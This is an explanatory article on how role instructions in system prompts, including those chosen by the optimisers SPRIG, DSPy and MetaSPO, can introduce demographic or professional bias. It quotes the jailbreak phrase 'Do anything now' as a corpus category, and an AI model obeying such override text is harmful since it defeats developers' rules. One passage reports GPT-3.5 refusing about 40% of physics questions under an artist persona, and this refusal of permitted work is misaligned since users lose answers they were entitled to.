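# Demographic and professional bias from role instructions in automatically optimised system prompts

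## System prompts, role instructions and what counts as bias

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a large language model receives before any message from the user. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The developer of an application usually writes its system prompt, which stays in place for the whole conversation. A user message is what the person types, and it normally concerns only their immediate request. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the system prompt tells the model to provide healthy recipes, the user asks what to cook, and the model suggests healthy dishes even though the user never mentioned health.

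When a system prompt conflicts with a user's instructions, the system prompt is supposed to take precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for the models behind ChatGPT, ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. OpenAI reserves the term "system message" for its own text and calls a developer's standing instructions a "developer message". Users often see neither. Neumann and colleagues call both "system prompts", which is a convenient broader term.

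Many system prompts include a role instruction, which assigns the model an occupation or a social role, such as "You are a mathematician" or "You are a professor". "Persona" is a broader term for any identity that a prompt assigns, including an occupation, a demographic group or a fictional character.

Role instructions are very common in system prompts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts, mostly from public repositories and some from official releases, and sorted their contents into seven topics. One topic, "AI Role & Identity", covers instructions about who the AI is and what part it should play. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, report that over 90% of the prompts contain such instructions. This figure needs some care because more than 1,100 of the prompts belong to small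 single-purpose chatbots, where a role is central to the purpose, and because the topic includes "helpful assistant" as well as true occupations.

Developers write roles for several reasons. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide for developers using Claude models, recommends a role to focus the model's behaviour and tone, and says that even one sentence makes a difference. An earlier version also promised better accuracy in complex work such as legal analysis. That promise is doubtful, because Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on factual questions and found no average gain over using no role. The doubt does not extend to tone and point of view, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expressly leaves for developers and users to steer.

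People no longer choose all role instructions by hand. A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes, scores and selects prompts automatically. One such program, SPRIG, assembles system prompts from a list of ready-made sentences that includes roles. If an optimiser keeps "You are a professor" because average benchmark accuracy went up, nobody has checked the sentence's other effects.

### Why one sentence can move every answer

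A language model does not hold one fixed reply to each question. It assigns probabilities to possible replies and draws one. Write s for the system prompt, x for the user's input and y for the reply. The reply is then a draw from p(y | s, x), the probability of y given both texts. The model produces y one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

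p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The system prompt s appears in every factor of the formula, and the developer sends the same s with every x. Changing one sentence of s can therefore alter the odds of every word in every reply to every user. Early differences also lead to later ones, since a reply that opens with a caveat tends to continue differently from one that opens with a verdict. The formula shows only that the reply to any question could change, so the size of the change in practice has to be measured.

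It is less obvious why an occupation should affect more than vocabulary. The usual explanation goes back to training. A model predicts text better if it picks up on who is writing, and in ordinary text an occupation comes as a bundle. Professors have their own words and their own habits (they qualify, they cite, they recommend further reading), and writers also tend to picture a professor as a particular kind of person, of a certain age, sex and class. Predicting text rewards all of these regularities alike, the useful and the accidental. With z for the kind of speaker, one can split the distribution:

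p(y | s, x) = Σ_z p(z | s, x) × p(y | z, s, x)

This is ordinary probability and doesn't prove anything about what happens inside a model, but it makes the explanation precise. The instruction "You are a professor" puts more weight on professor-like speakers, and therefore on whatever accompanies them in the training text.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the training part in *The Assistant Axis*. They used system prompts to put three models into 275 roles, recorded the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) and looked for the main directions along which the roles differ. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. They also fed the same texts to a version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and found nearly identical directions.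 The differences between personas therefore seem to come from the original training text rather than from later training in how to behave, though this comparison covers only one model.

### A role inside the model

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues asked a narrower question, closer to role instructions, about whether assigning a model an occupation changes its activations consistently, even when the user's question has nothing to do with the job. They tested two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with six roles, including a general professor, a professor of corporate law, a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a cashier. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's activations with no role assigned from its activations under the role. They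 then averaged these differences over the questions, giving the own-field and other-field sets equal weight, to get a "role vector", a direction in the space of activations. They repeated the extraction 30 times per role.

The vectors were stable across repeated extractions. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, which lets answers vary from run to run, two extractions of the same role had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9 on both models, where 1 means the same direction. Every extraction was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other, even for the two professors. A more informative test compared vectors from questions in a role's own field with vectors from questions outside it. On Qwen, the mean cosine similarity was 0.79 when both vectors came from the same role and 0.37 when they came from different roles; on Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. The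 vectors therefore still reflected the role when the questions came from outside its field. The exception was the Llama cashier, whose vectors from such questions matched the right role in only 10% of extractions at one temperature.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then added the vectors to the activations of models that had no role in their prompts. On Qwen, the share of answers fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%. On Llama, the largest gain was 7 percentage points, so a clear internal trace does not guarantee a clear change in behaviour.

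Two features of the design limit how far its results apply to a sentence like "You are a professor". The role prompts described the habits and reasoning of each occupation, so they were richer than a bare job title, and the vectors drew only on answers in which a judging model could already see the role. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) helps with the first limitation because its persona prompts averaged under 14 tokens. Usama and Chang ran 100 general queries with and without each system prompt and counted a layer as changed when a standard similarity score between the two runs fell below 0.95. Across 14 models, persona prompts changed about 50% of the layers on average and minimal prompts about 5%. "Python programmer" changed more layers than "kindergarten teacher". Short role instructions evidently do affect a model's computation, but the size of the effect varied widely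 between models, and the measure does not show the direction of the change.

### Four effects of the same sentence

The word "bias" covers several things, which a role can change separately. The hypothetical examples below compare a model with and without the system prompt "You are a professor."

The role may change accuracy. The model gets more exam questions right than before, or fewer.

A role instruction in a system prompt may change how much prejudice the model expresses about social groups. For example, when asked for a short story set in a laboratory, the model might make the lead scientist a man and the cleaner an immigrant more often than it would without the role.

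A role instruction may change how equally the model treats the people it judges. For example, a model told to act as a professor might score a CV for a research post higher under the name Emily than the same CV under the name Fatima.

Finally, a role instruction may shift the model's judgement towards what people in that occupation tend to favour. For example, if a school leaver asks whether to take a paid apprenticeship or a university place, a model told to act as a professor may lean towards university because professors tend to recommend it.

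The story and the CVs both show demographic bias, a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people by gender, race, age or a similar attribute. In the terms of Neumann and colleagues' 2025 paper, the story shows representational bias, where outputs reflect or reinforce stereotypes, and the CVs show allocative bias, where a group loses out on resources. It helps to test for the two separately, because a model can write courteously about every group and still rank one of them lower, which makes unbiased text weak evidence of fair decisions. The school leaver's case shows professional bias, which need not involve any social group. It is a systematic tilt towards what is typical of the assigned occupation when the task does not call for it.

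Of the effects on this list, a benchmark score measures only accuracy, and it can mislead readers about why accuracy changed. Kang, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, gave college physics questions to GPT-3.5, now an old model. It got 54% right with no persona, 52% as a scientist and 28% as an artist. As an artist, the model declined to answer about 40% of the questions, typically because it said science lay outside an artist's expertise. If those questions were of ordinary difficulty, the refusals alone explain roughly 22 of the 26 points lost. The lower score therefore partly reflected the model's reluctance to answer outside its assigned occupation, rather than a loss of knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, the artist role rarely led to refusals, and the score fell only from 48% to 44%.

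### When a shift is a bias

Developers add roles to shift a model's answers, so a shift is not by itself a bias. Anthropic's earlier guide gives an example of an intended shift. Without a role, the model summarises a software licence and describes it as standard. Given the role of general counsel of a large technology company, it calls the terms grossly unfavourable and advises against signing. A company vetting a contract would want this caution, but the same role instruction would introduce a professional bias in a service that explains contracts neutrally to both parties.

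Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, turned this thought into measurements. They laid down what a persona ought to do to performance before looking at what it does. An expert in the subject of a task should do at least as well as the model with no persona. A relevant attribute such as education should move performance in the expected direction, so an "uneducated" persona that scores worse is behaving as intended. An irrelevant attribute, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. If M(p, T) is the score of persona p on task T, and ∅ stands for no persona, the effect of the persona is

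Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

and the robustness of a model on T is the lowest value of Adv over a set of irrelevant personas. Ideally it is zero.

In tests of nine open models on 27 tasks, expert personas helped or made no significant difference in at least 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, should have had no effect, but they significantly affected performance in 14% to 59% of tasks. Most of these effects were negative, and the largest drops were close to 30 percentage points. The measure uses only the worst result among six colours or twelve names, so it picks up more chance losses than a test of one name would, and the percentages overstate the effect of a typical name. However, the drop also appears in a regression on average effects, so choosing the worst result does not fully explain it. This case is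 easy to judge because nobody could have intended a favourite colour to affect a mathematics score.

The developer's intent is a weaker test of bias when a role instruction changes how a model treats different groups of people. A developer may legitimately want a professor's pedantry or a lawyer's suspicion, but a system that scored Fatima's CV below Emily's would be biased even if the developer wanted that result. For demographic differences, the test has to be whether the attribute matters to the task. Age, for example, is relevant to the dose of a medicine but not to the mark on an essay. The wording of a prompt also does not reveal its effects. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) distinguishes the behaviour a system prompt is meant to produce from the model's actual behaviour, and notes that the two do not always match. "You are a professor" does not mention gender or race, but it could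 still affect how the model treats either.

Testing for bias takes two kinds of comparison. The first uses counterfactual pairs, inputs that are identical except for one attribute, such as the gender of the person described. In the notation above, s stays fixed and x changes only in that attribute, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the change. Because replies are sampled at random, distinguishing a consistent difference from noise takes many pairs and a statistical test.

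Ablation removes one component from the system prompt, keeps the rest of the prompt and the inputs the same, and measures what changes. A component here is one self-contained sentence of the prompt. Anthropic's contract example is not a clean ablation, because the version with the role also tells the model that the software will run the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion. Either addition might have made the answer sterner.

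To show that a role causes demographic bias, a study needs both comparisons, between names and between prompts with and without the role. Suppose the model scores Emily four points above Fatima under the professor role. If the gap is still three points without the role, the model was already biased and the role added one point. The version without the role is not a neutral baseline, though. Lu and colleagues found that a model with no assigned role sits near one extreme of the main direction along which personas differ, close to consultants, reviewers and evaluators. If removing the role changes nothing, the professor and the default assistant may therefore just have the same bias.

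## SPRIG: a genetic search over a list of prompt sentences

SPRIG (System Prompt Refinement for Increased Generalization) combines ready-made sentences into system prompts and keeps the combinations that score best on a large set of benchmarks. Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (*SPRIG*, 2026) designed it to find a single system prompt that raises performance across many tasks, because most earlier optimisers tune instructions for one task at a time and need a new search for each new task.

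The paper has two versions, an early one from October 2024 and one published in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Both test the same three language models and start from the same 300 sentences, 43 of which are role instructions, but the resulting prompts are very different. The differences help show what this kind of search does with roles.

### From 300 sentences to 9,000

Zhang and colleagues collected 300 prompt components and sorted them by hand into nine categories. The search starts from this collection, called the component corpus.

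| Category | Example | Collected | Share of the 300 | Growth needed to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good property | "You are an empathetic assistant." | 146 | 48.7% | 7-fold |
| Role | "You are a mathematician." | 43 | 14.3% | 23-fold |
| Style | "Write a humorous answer." | 22 | 7.3% | 45-fold |
| Chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step." | 18 | 6.0% | 56-fold |
| Emotion | "This is important to my career." | 17 | 5.7% | 59-fold |
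| Safety | "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'." | 16 | 5.3% | 63-fold |
| Behavioural | "Before you respond, rephrase the question." | 16 | 5.3% | 63-fold |
| Scenario | "You will receive a $200 tip if you answer correctly." | 13 | 4.3% | 77-fold |
| Jailbreak | "Do anything now." | 9 | 3.0% | 111-fold |

Zhang and colleagues describe the 300 sentences as written by people and taken from the literature, but they label both of their "good property" examples synthetic, and the "good property" category makes up almost half the list. Their role examples come from Zheng and colleagues' study of 162 roles.

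Any count of roles depends on how the categories are defined. "You are an AI assistant" counts as a role, while "You are a diligent assistant" would count as a good property. The role category therefore includes both occupations and sentences that only tell the model it is an assistant.

The 2024 search used the 300 sentences directly. For the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand every category to 1,000 sentences. In each round, a script picked three sentences at random from the category's current pool and used them, with a one-line description of the category, to prompt GPT-4o for 50 more. The new sentences were supposed to be diverse and creative, and did not have to follow the structure of the examples. The script then added them to the pool, so the examples in the next round could include sentences GPT-4o had written.

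If GPT-4o returned 50 usable sentences every round, the role category needed 20 rounds to grow from 43 sentences to 1,000. GPT-4o's sentences would have outnumbered the collected ones after the first round. Over all 20 rounds, GPT-4o would have seen 60 examples, of which only about ten on average would have come from the original 43.

The expansion also changed the balance of the corpus, because it gave every category an equal quota regardless of how often developers use such sentences. The number of roles rose 23-fold, from 43 to 1,000, but their share fell from 14.3% of 300 sentences to 11.1% of 9,000. Good properties fell from nearly half of the corpus to 11.1%, while jailbreak sentences, which try to override a model's rules, rose from 3% to 11.1%.

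### How SPRIG scores a prompt

A prompt optimiser needs a fitness score, the number it tries to raise. SPRIG uses average performance on 42 benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, common sense, language, faithfulness (mainly following instructions exactly) and social understanding. If M_b(s) is the model's result on benchmark b under system prompt s, the fitness score is

F(s) = (1/42) × Σ_b M_b(s)

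For most benchmarks, M_b is the share of correct answers. For classification tasks with uneven labels, it is F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For one open-ended test, it depends on how closely the wording matches reference answers. All the measures run from 0 to 1, and every benchmark has equal weight.

Computing F means running the language model on questions from all 42 benchmarks, which is too slow for thousands of prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a much smaller network that reads a system prompt and estimates how well it will do. To get training data, they assembled 10,000 random prompts of up to 30 components, with short prompts more common than long ones, and ran them all on the benchmarks. They then formed 100,000 pairs of prompts and trained the network to minimise, for each pair,

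L = −log σ(r(a) − r(b) − m)

Here a is the higher-scoring prompt, b is the lower-scoring one, r is the reward model's estimate, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin m is the actual difference in benchmark score. If a scored 86% and b scored 80%, m is 6, and the loss becomes small only when the reward model's estimate for a is well over 6 points above its estimate for b.

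The reward model's ranking of prompts it had not seen had a correlation of 0.59 with the true ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to separate strong prompts from weak ones, but the reward model still makes many errors among prompts of similar quality. It also learns only from benchmark scores, so if two prompts get the same score and one of them makes the language model treat women's CVs worse, nothing in the training data would lead the reward model to rank that prompt lower.

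### One round of the search

SPRIG is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of prompts, discards the weak ones and builds new ones from the rest. The initial population is the 9,000 sentences of the corpus, each used as a prompt on its own. Each round of the search has four steps.

1. The reward model scores every prompt, and SPRIG discards the bottom half.
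2. SPRIG takes the top 10% of the remaining prompts and either edits them or crosses them with other survivors, until the population is back at 9,000.
3. It picks 100 prompts at random from the new population and runs them on the 42 benchmarks.
4. It trains the reward model further on those 100 results, mixed with some of the older ones.

After 25 rounds, Zhang and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation questions. They ran the search once for each language model, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. In each round, the search scores only about 1% of the population on the real benchmarks, so it keeps or discards most prompts based on the reward model's estimate.

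Each time SPRIG changes a prompt, it uses crossover with a probability of 81.5%. Crossover pools the sentences of two parent prompts and draws k of them at random for the child. It draws k from a normal distribution with a mean of the parents' average length and a standard deviation of a quarter of the difference between their lengths. If both parents have four sentences, the standard deviation is zero and the child also has four.

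The remaining changes are mutations of a single prompt. SPRIG deletes a sentence (5%), swaps two sentences (5%), merges two into one (2.5%), rephrases one (2.5%) or asks GPT-4o to add one or two (3.5%). Most additions are meant to be useful, but in 1% of cases SPRIG deliberately asks GPT-4o for redundant or generic sentences, giving "Be polite." as an example.

These rules give GPT-4o more influence than you would expect from the small percentages. Crossing two single-sentence prompts only returns one of them, because the child must have length one. In a population that starts as single sentences, the first longer prompts can therefore come only from GPT-4o's additions. Crossover can recombine sentences freely after that, but by then GPT-4o has already expanded the corpus and lengthened the prompts.

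### What won in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested SPRIG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three fairly small open models from 2024. The average score was 0.523 with an empty system prompt, 0.597 with the well-known instruction "Let's think step by step", and 0.629 with the prompts that SPRIG found. The step-by-step instruction alone therefore produced about 70% of SPRIG's total gain, though SPRIG's advantage over it is statistically significant (p = 0.0002 in a paired test).

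ProTeGi, an optimiser that writes separate instructions for every task, reached 0.654. Using both methods together gave 0.671.

The gains depended heavily on the model. The best prompt for Qwen raised Qwen's score by 13 points but Mistral's by only 1. On larger models from the same three families, the optimised system prompts did not significantly raise scores by themselves. Different sentences might therefore work best on today's much stronger models.

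All three winning prompts are short and consist mainly of advice on method. Llama's has two sentences, both about breaking the problem into smaller parts. Mistral's has three, about planning and working step by step. Qwen's begins with "Ask clarifying questions if the problem statement is ambiguous", followed by two sentences about dividing up the task.

None of these prompts contains a role or the safety sentence "Avoid stereotyping and provide balanced perspectives", although that sentence was in the corpus from the start. Under the fitness score, the search favoured keeping a safeguard only if it raised benchmark results.

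The absence of roles from the three winning prompts is weak evidence that the search removes roles, because the prompts have only eight sentences between them. Eight sentences drawn at random from a corpus in which one in nine is a role would have a (8/9)⁸, or about 39%, chance of including no roles.

The counts from the whole search are more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared how often SPRIG picked each type of component with how often random selection would have. SPRIG picked roles far less often than chance, even though vendors' guides often recommend them. The number of chain-of-thought and behavioural sentences increased quickly and settled at around two or three per prompt.

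A follow-up study, *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), partly supports this result. The researchers built a similar corpus of 10,000 components and combined them at random into 1,000 system prompts. They tested the prompts on three models in five languages, using academic questions, mathematics problems and moral judgements. In a regression, role sentences were associated with lower accuracy and less consistent answers across languages. In the outputs, role, style and behavioural sentences sometimes led the models to favour a manner of speaking over the task, which may explain these results.

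The two studies disagree, however, about behavioural sentences, which spread quickly in the SPRIG search but were associated with lower accuracy in the follow-up. The value of a category evidently depends on the models, languages and benchmarks, and roles could do better on a different set of benchmarks. Roles declined in the SPRIG search because they did not improve the score, regardless of any bias they carried.

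### What won in 2024

Prompts in the October 2024 version included more sentences about who the assistant is. Good prompts in that search contained roughly one role and several good properties. Five of the six sentences in Llama's winning prompt described the assistant. Four were good properties, such as "You are a diligent assistant", and the fifth, "You are a helpful AI assistant", counts as a role under SPRIG's definition.

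Mistral's winning prompt had seven sentences. Two asked for step-by-step work, and one asked the model to restate the question. The others included "You are a progressive assistant" and "You're in a dystopia where no AI is left alive". Qwen's winning prompt had three sentences and asked, among other things, for an answer that makes the reader happy.

No occupation appears in any of these prompts, so even the search that was more favourable to roles did not select a mathematician or a professor. But the word "progressive" shows that a prompt sentence can raise bias concerns without naming an occupation. The word can mean "forward-looking" or "politically left of centre", and a model that reads it in the political sense might answer political questions differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test which sense Mistral followed, and a benchmark average would not show it.

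The mix of sentence types in these prompts also resembles the mix in the corpus. In 2024, good properties made up 49% of the corpus and, by a count from the printed prompts, seven of the 16 winning sentences (44%). In 2026, they made up 11% of the corpus and none of the eight winning sentences. We would expect this pattern if many good properties have little effect on the score and appear mainly because they are common in the corpus. The follow-up study found no significant effect of good properties on performance, which is consistent with this explanation.

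The comparison is inconclusive because Zhang and colleagues changed both the search method and the corpus between the two versions, and because sixteen sentences are a small sample. Still, users of such a tool have reason to check what the corpus contains and in what proportions, since those proportions may show up in the result.

### A warning without a measurement

Zhang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that optimisation may reinforce biases in the corpus. They give the example of "any systematic downstream behavioral changes from prompting an LLM to be a 'professor'", which they say could spread stereotypes or discriminatory behaviour. Both versions of the paper include this warning, although roles did much worse in the second.

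The SPRIG paper does not measure demographic bias in either version. None of the 42 benchmarks compares a model's answers about people who differ only in gender, race or age, so the paper gives no evidence about whether the winning prompts are biased.

Even a prompt without roles may have side effects. Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' internal activations on 420 questions and plotted the two main directions of variation. The optimised system prompts moved the activations into a new region, further away than "Let's think step by step" did, while the task-specific instructions from ProTeGi caused only small local shifts. This is consistent with a system prompt affecting the model's behaviour broadly, though the plot does not show what changed in the answers.

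Step-by-step instructions, which dominate the winning prompts of 2026, can also make bias worse. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting as a way to reduce social bias in programs written by language models, and found that it increased bias in most models. The bias score rose from 60.6% to 72.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 40.1% to 55.5% for codechat-bison. These results come from code written by models that are now old and may not carry over to SPRIG's prompts, but they show that a prompt can increase bias even if it only tells the model how to reason.

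Bias in the corpus can survive the search in at least three ways: through GPT-4o's expansion, the lack of selection against neutral sentences, and the benchmark labels.

### GPT-4o multiplies the patterns in its examples

In the expansion step, GPT-4o continues a list, and a continuation tends to resemble what came before. If 80% of the roles in the pool were professional jobs such as lawyer or engineer, the chance that all three examples are professional would be 0.8³, or about 51%. In about half of the rounds, the examples would include no cleaner, farmer or shop assistant, and the 50 new roles might also be mostly professional. Those roles would then enter the pool and supply examples for later rounds.

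Asking for diverse and creative sentences works against this, and could produce a wider range of jobs than the original 43. But GPT-4o may also add its own associations. If it tends to write "You are a brilliant surgeon" but "You are a caring nurse", it introduces a pattern that was not in the collected sentences. Each sentence looks harmless by itself, so the pattern is visible only when someone compares many of them.

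The 2024 version listed its reliance on sentences collected by people as a limitation that might introduce bias, and suggested expanding the corpus automatically. The 2026 version does so, but it starts from the same 300 sentences, so the expansion adds variety without removing any bias in the originals.

Research in a related setting shows that bias can pass through model-generated text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed real data with data written by a language model, then trained that model further on the mixture. When the task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, the added data raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women. In a separate task, the model's recommended salaries rose for both sexes, but more for men. The effects grew when they repeated the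 training over several rounds.

Li and colleagues wrote most of the generation prompts in that study to produce biased text on purpose, but they also included a neutral prompt with no cues about gender, which is closer to what SPRIG does. The neutral prompt led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. They attribute this to the lack of gender balancing in the generated biographies, which suggests that a prompt can bring out a model's existing bias without mentioning gender.

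This is only an analogy for SPRIG. Li and colleagues trained the model on the generated text, which changed its weights, whereas SPRIG only places generated sentences in a prompt, and GPT-4o does not learn from the sentences it adds to the pool. The list of roles could still be unbalanced, but nobody can infer how unbalanced it is from the results on biographies. Counting the occupations and adjectives in the 1,000 generated roles would check this directly.

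### Nothing selects against a neutral sentence

A component is neutral if it neither raises nor lowers the fitness score. If "You are a professor" makes the model harsher on some applicants but leaves the benchmark average unchanged, SPRIG treats it as neutral and does not select for or against it.

A small calculation shows what crossover does to it. The arithmetic is the present author's and does not appear in *SPRIG*. Take two parent prompts of four sentences each, all eight different, and a child made of four sentences drawn at random from the eight. There are 70 possible children, and 35 of them contain any given sentence. The sentence therefore reaches the child with probability

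35/70 = 1/2

The sentence is in one of the two parents before crossover and, on average, in half of the children afterwards. Crossover alone therefore does not change the average frequency of a neutral sentence.

The result holds only if the parents have no sentence in common. If they share one, the pool has only seven different sentences, and the child inherits the shared one with probability 4/7, even though both parents had it. Crossover therefore reduces the frequency of sentences that have become very common. This hardly matters at first in a population that starts with 9,000 different sentences, but it matters more as the survivors become more alike.

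Although the average stays constant, some neutral sentences spread and others disappear by luck, as neutral genes do in a small population of animals. A neutral sentence also gets copied if it happens to be in the same prompt as a strong step-by-step instruction. SPRIG refills half of the population, about 4,500 prompts, from the top 10% of survivors, so each of these top prompts has at least five offspring on average.

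Sharing a prompt with a strong sentence tends to preserve a neutral one only briefly. If a four-sentence prompt contains both sentences and its partner contains neither, a child that inherits the strong sentence has a 3/7 chance of inheriting the neutral one too. After three such crossings in a row, the chance falls to about 8%. The neutral sentence lasts longer if it is already common among the partners.

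Sentences that slightly lower the score can persist in much the same way, because the reward model ranks prompts imperfectly and will often miss a loss of a few tenths of a point. In practice, "neutral" includes every sentence whose effect is too small for the reward model to detect.

Roles as a category were not neutral in this sense, since SPRIG picked them less often than chance and the follow-up study linked them to lower accuracy. This is reassuring for anyone worried about biased roles, but the category average covers 1,000 different sentences, and some of them may have almost no effect on the score. The argument applies more directly to good properties, safety sentences and jailbreaks, for which the follow-up found no significant effect. This group includes both "You are a progressive assistant" and "Avoid stereotyping and provide balanced perspectives". Selecting for accuracy therefore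 gives no reason to remove the first or keep the second.

A sentence can survive in the population without reaching the final prompt. The winning prompts of 2026 have two or three sentences each, so any particular neutral sentence will almost certainly be left out, though it is much more likely that at least one gets in. Qwen's instruction to ask clarifying questions may be an example, because a benchmark has no user to answer them. Only an ablation could show whether the instruction contributes anything, and Zhang and colleagues do not report one for the winning prompts.

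### Benchmark labels can reward a biased sentence

Twelve of SPRIG's 42 benchmarks test social understanding, such as whether a post is offensive, polite, humorous, sexist or a complaint. Benchmarks like these score answers against people's judgements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that many of the labels come from crowdsourced annotators in Western contexts.

Suppose that annotators tended to mark a blunt request as rude when people in another culture would find it normal. A role such as "You are an etiquette teacher" might lead the model to rate blunt requests the same way. Its answers would match the labels more often, its score on the politeness task would rise, and SPRIG would promote the sentence, thereby selecting for the annotators' bias.

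The social tasks carry enough weight for this to matter. Together they make up 12/42 of the fitness score, or about 29%. If a sentence raised the result on each social task by 7 points and lowered it on each of the other 30 tasks by 2 points, the average would change by

(12 × 7 − 30 × 2) / 42 ≈ +0.6 points

The sentence would count as an improvement even though it made the model worse at most tasks. This example uses invented figures with SPRIG's actual weights.

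Zhang and colleagues report that optimisation significantly improved the social understanding scores. The improvement may come from more careful reading, from closer agreement with the annotators' own norms, or from both, and the published averages are not enough to tell which. Not all the labels push towards bias. One of the benchmarks rewards a model for recognising sexist posts, so a sentence that made the model worse at recognising sexism would lower its score there. But the score covers only recognising sexism in posts, which is a different skill from treating men and women alike in decisions.

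The follow-up study shows how easily a fitness score can reward a cultural preference. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues adapted SPRIG to five languages and based one eighth of the score on consistency, the share of questions that a model answers identically in every language. Their benchmarks included moral judgements, and they note that some answers may properly differ between cultures. A system prompt that made the model give American moral judgements in Hindi and Chinese as well would still earn points for consistency.

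The score in the same experiment also penalised uneven accuracy between languages, and the unevenness fell during the search. SPRIG can evidently reduce a disparity when the fitness score measures it, and the search could include a limit on demographic bias in a similar way.

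## Optimisers that write the system prompt themselves, and a fairness test of one result

SPRIG searches over a fixed list of sentences, which a user can read before the search begins. Other optimisers have no such list. Instead, a language model writes a whole prompt, a program scores it on example tasks, and the model revises it, often with some of the mistakes as input. Any role in the final prompt comes from the starting prompt, the instructions to the writing model, or that model's own tendencies.

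### A starship captain for grade-school mathematics

An early and odd example is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024), which tested whether encouraging phrases in a system prompt help a model with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Battle and Gollapudi combined openers such as "You are a professor of mathematics" with task descriptions and closers such as "This will be fun!" to make 60 system prompts. They ran these on Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on up to 100 questions. No phrase reliably helped every model.

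Battle and Gollapudi then had each model write its own prompt, using an optimiser from DSPy, a library for building programs that call language models. The optimiser tuned both the system message and a prefix that opens the model's answer. For Llama2-70B with 50 questions, the winning system message began "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence", and the answer prefix was a captain's log entry with a stardate. Nobody had supplied a science-fiction theme. They concluded that expressing an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

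Their figures give this conclusion little support. With the optimised prompt, the model solved 33 of the 50 questions used for optimisation, but only 26 of 50 separate evaluation questions. With no system message, it solved 30 of the same evaluation questions. A gap of four questions could easily be chance, but it favours having no system message. Battle and Gollapudi compared prompts by their average over both sets, so the optimised prompt's score included the questions used to select it. The best hand-written prompt had a similar advantage on the evaluation questions, because they chose it by its score on those. With that prompt, the model solved 34 of the evaluation questions and only 22 of the others.

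The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a Star Trek prompt improves arithmetic, but it shows that an automatic search can select a persona that no person chose, without good evidence that the persona is useful. Two of the paper's 12 optimised prompts cast the model as a character, and Llama2-70B, the largest of the three models, wrote both.

The other prompt is more relevant to demographic bias. It tells the model that important people have hired it to solve a problem and that the life of a president's advisor is at stake. The printed text then runs on into a stray passage about a volunteer at a health clinic whose patient is an elderly man. A prompt for school mathematics therefore included an occupation, an age and a sex. With this prompt, the model solved 60 of 100 evaluation questions, compared with 63 with no system message.

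### How MetaSPO revises a system prompt

Battle and Gollapudi tuned prompts for one kind of question. Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, wanted a system prompt that works across many tasks, which is also SPRIG's aim. Their method, MetaSPO, treats the system prompt s separately from the user prompt u, which describes a particular task (for example, "Rate this review from 1 to 5"). If q is a query, a its correct answer and f the score for a reply, MetaSPO looks for

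s* = argmax_s  mean over tasks T of [ mean over (q, a) in T of f(LLM(s, u_T*, q), a) ]

Here u_T* is the best user prompt for task T under the system prompt s. The best user prompts depend on the system prompt and vice versa, so MetaSPO alternates between improving the two.

1. It starts from a system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a user prompt for each task. Most of the experiments used four training tasks from one field, such as medicine or product reviews.
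2. For each task, it runs the model and collects wrong answers. It shows three of them to a writing model, GPT-4o mini, and asks what is wrong with the user prompt. It then asks for a better one.
3. It does this three times per task and keeps the three best user prompts.
4. It pools wrong answers from all the tasks, two from each, and asks the writing model what is wrong with the system prompt. It then asks for an improved system prompt, and repeats this until it has nine candidates.
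5. It scores the candidates and the current system prompt on all the tasks, using the improved user prompts, and keeps the best.

MetaSPO runs steps 2 to 5 three times. With four tasks, each round takes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 calls to the writing model for the user prompts and 9 × 2 = 18 for the system prompt. The three rounds therefore take 126 calls, which matches the total Choi and colleagues report.

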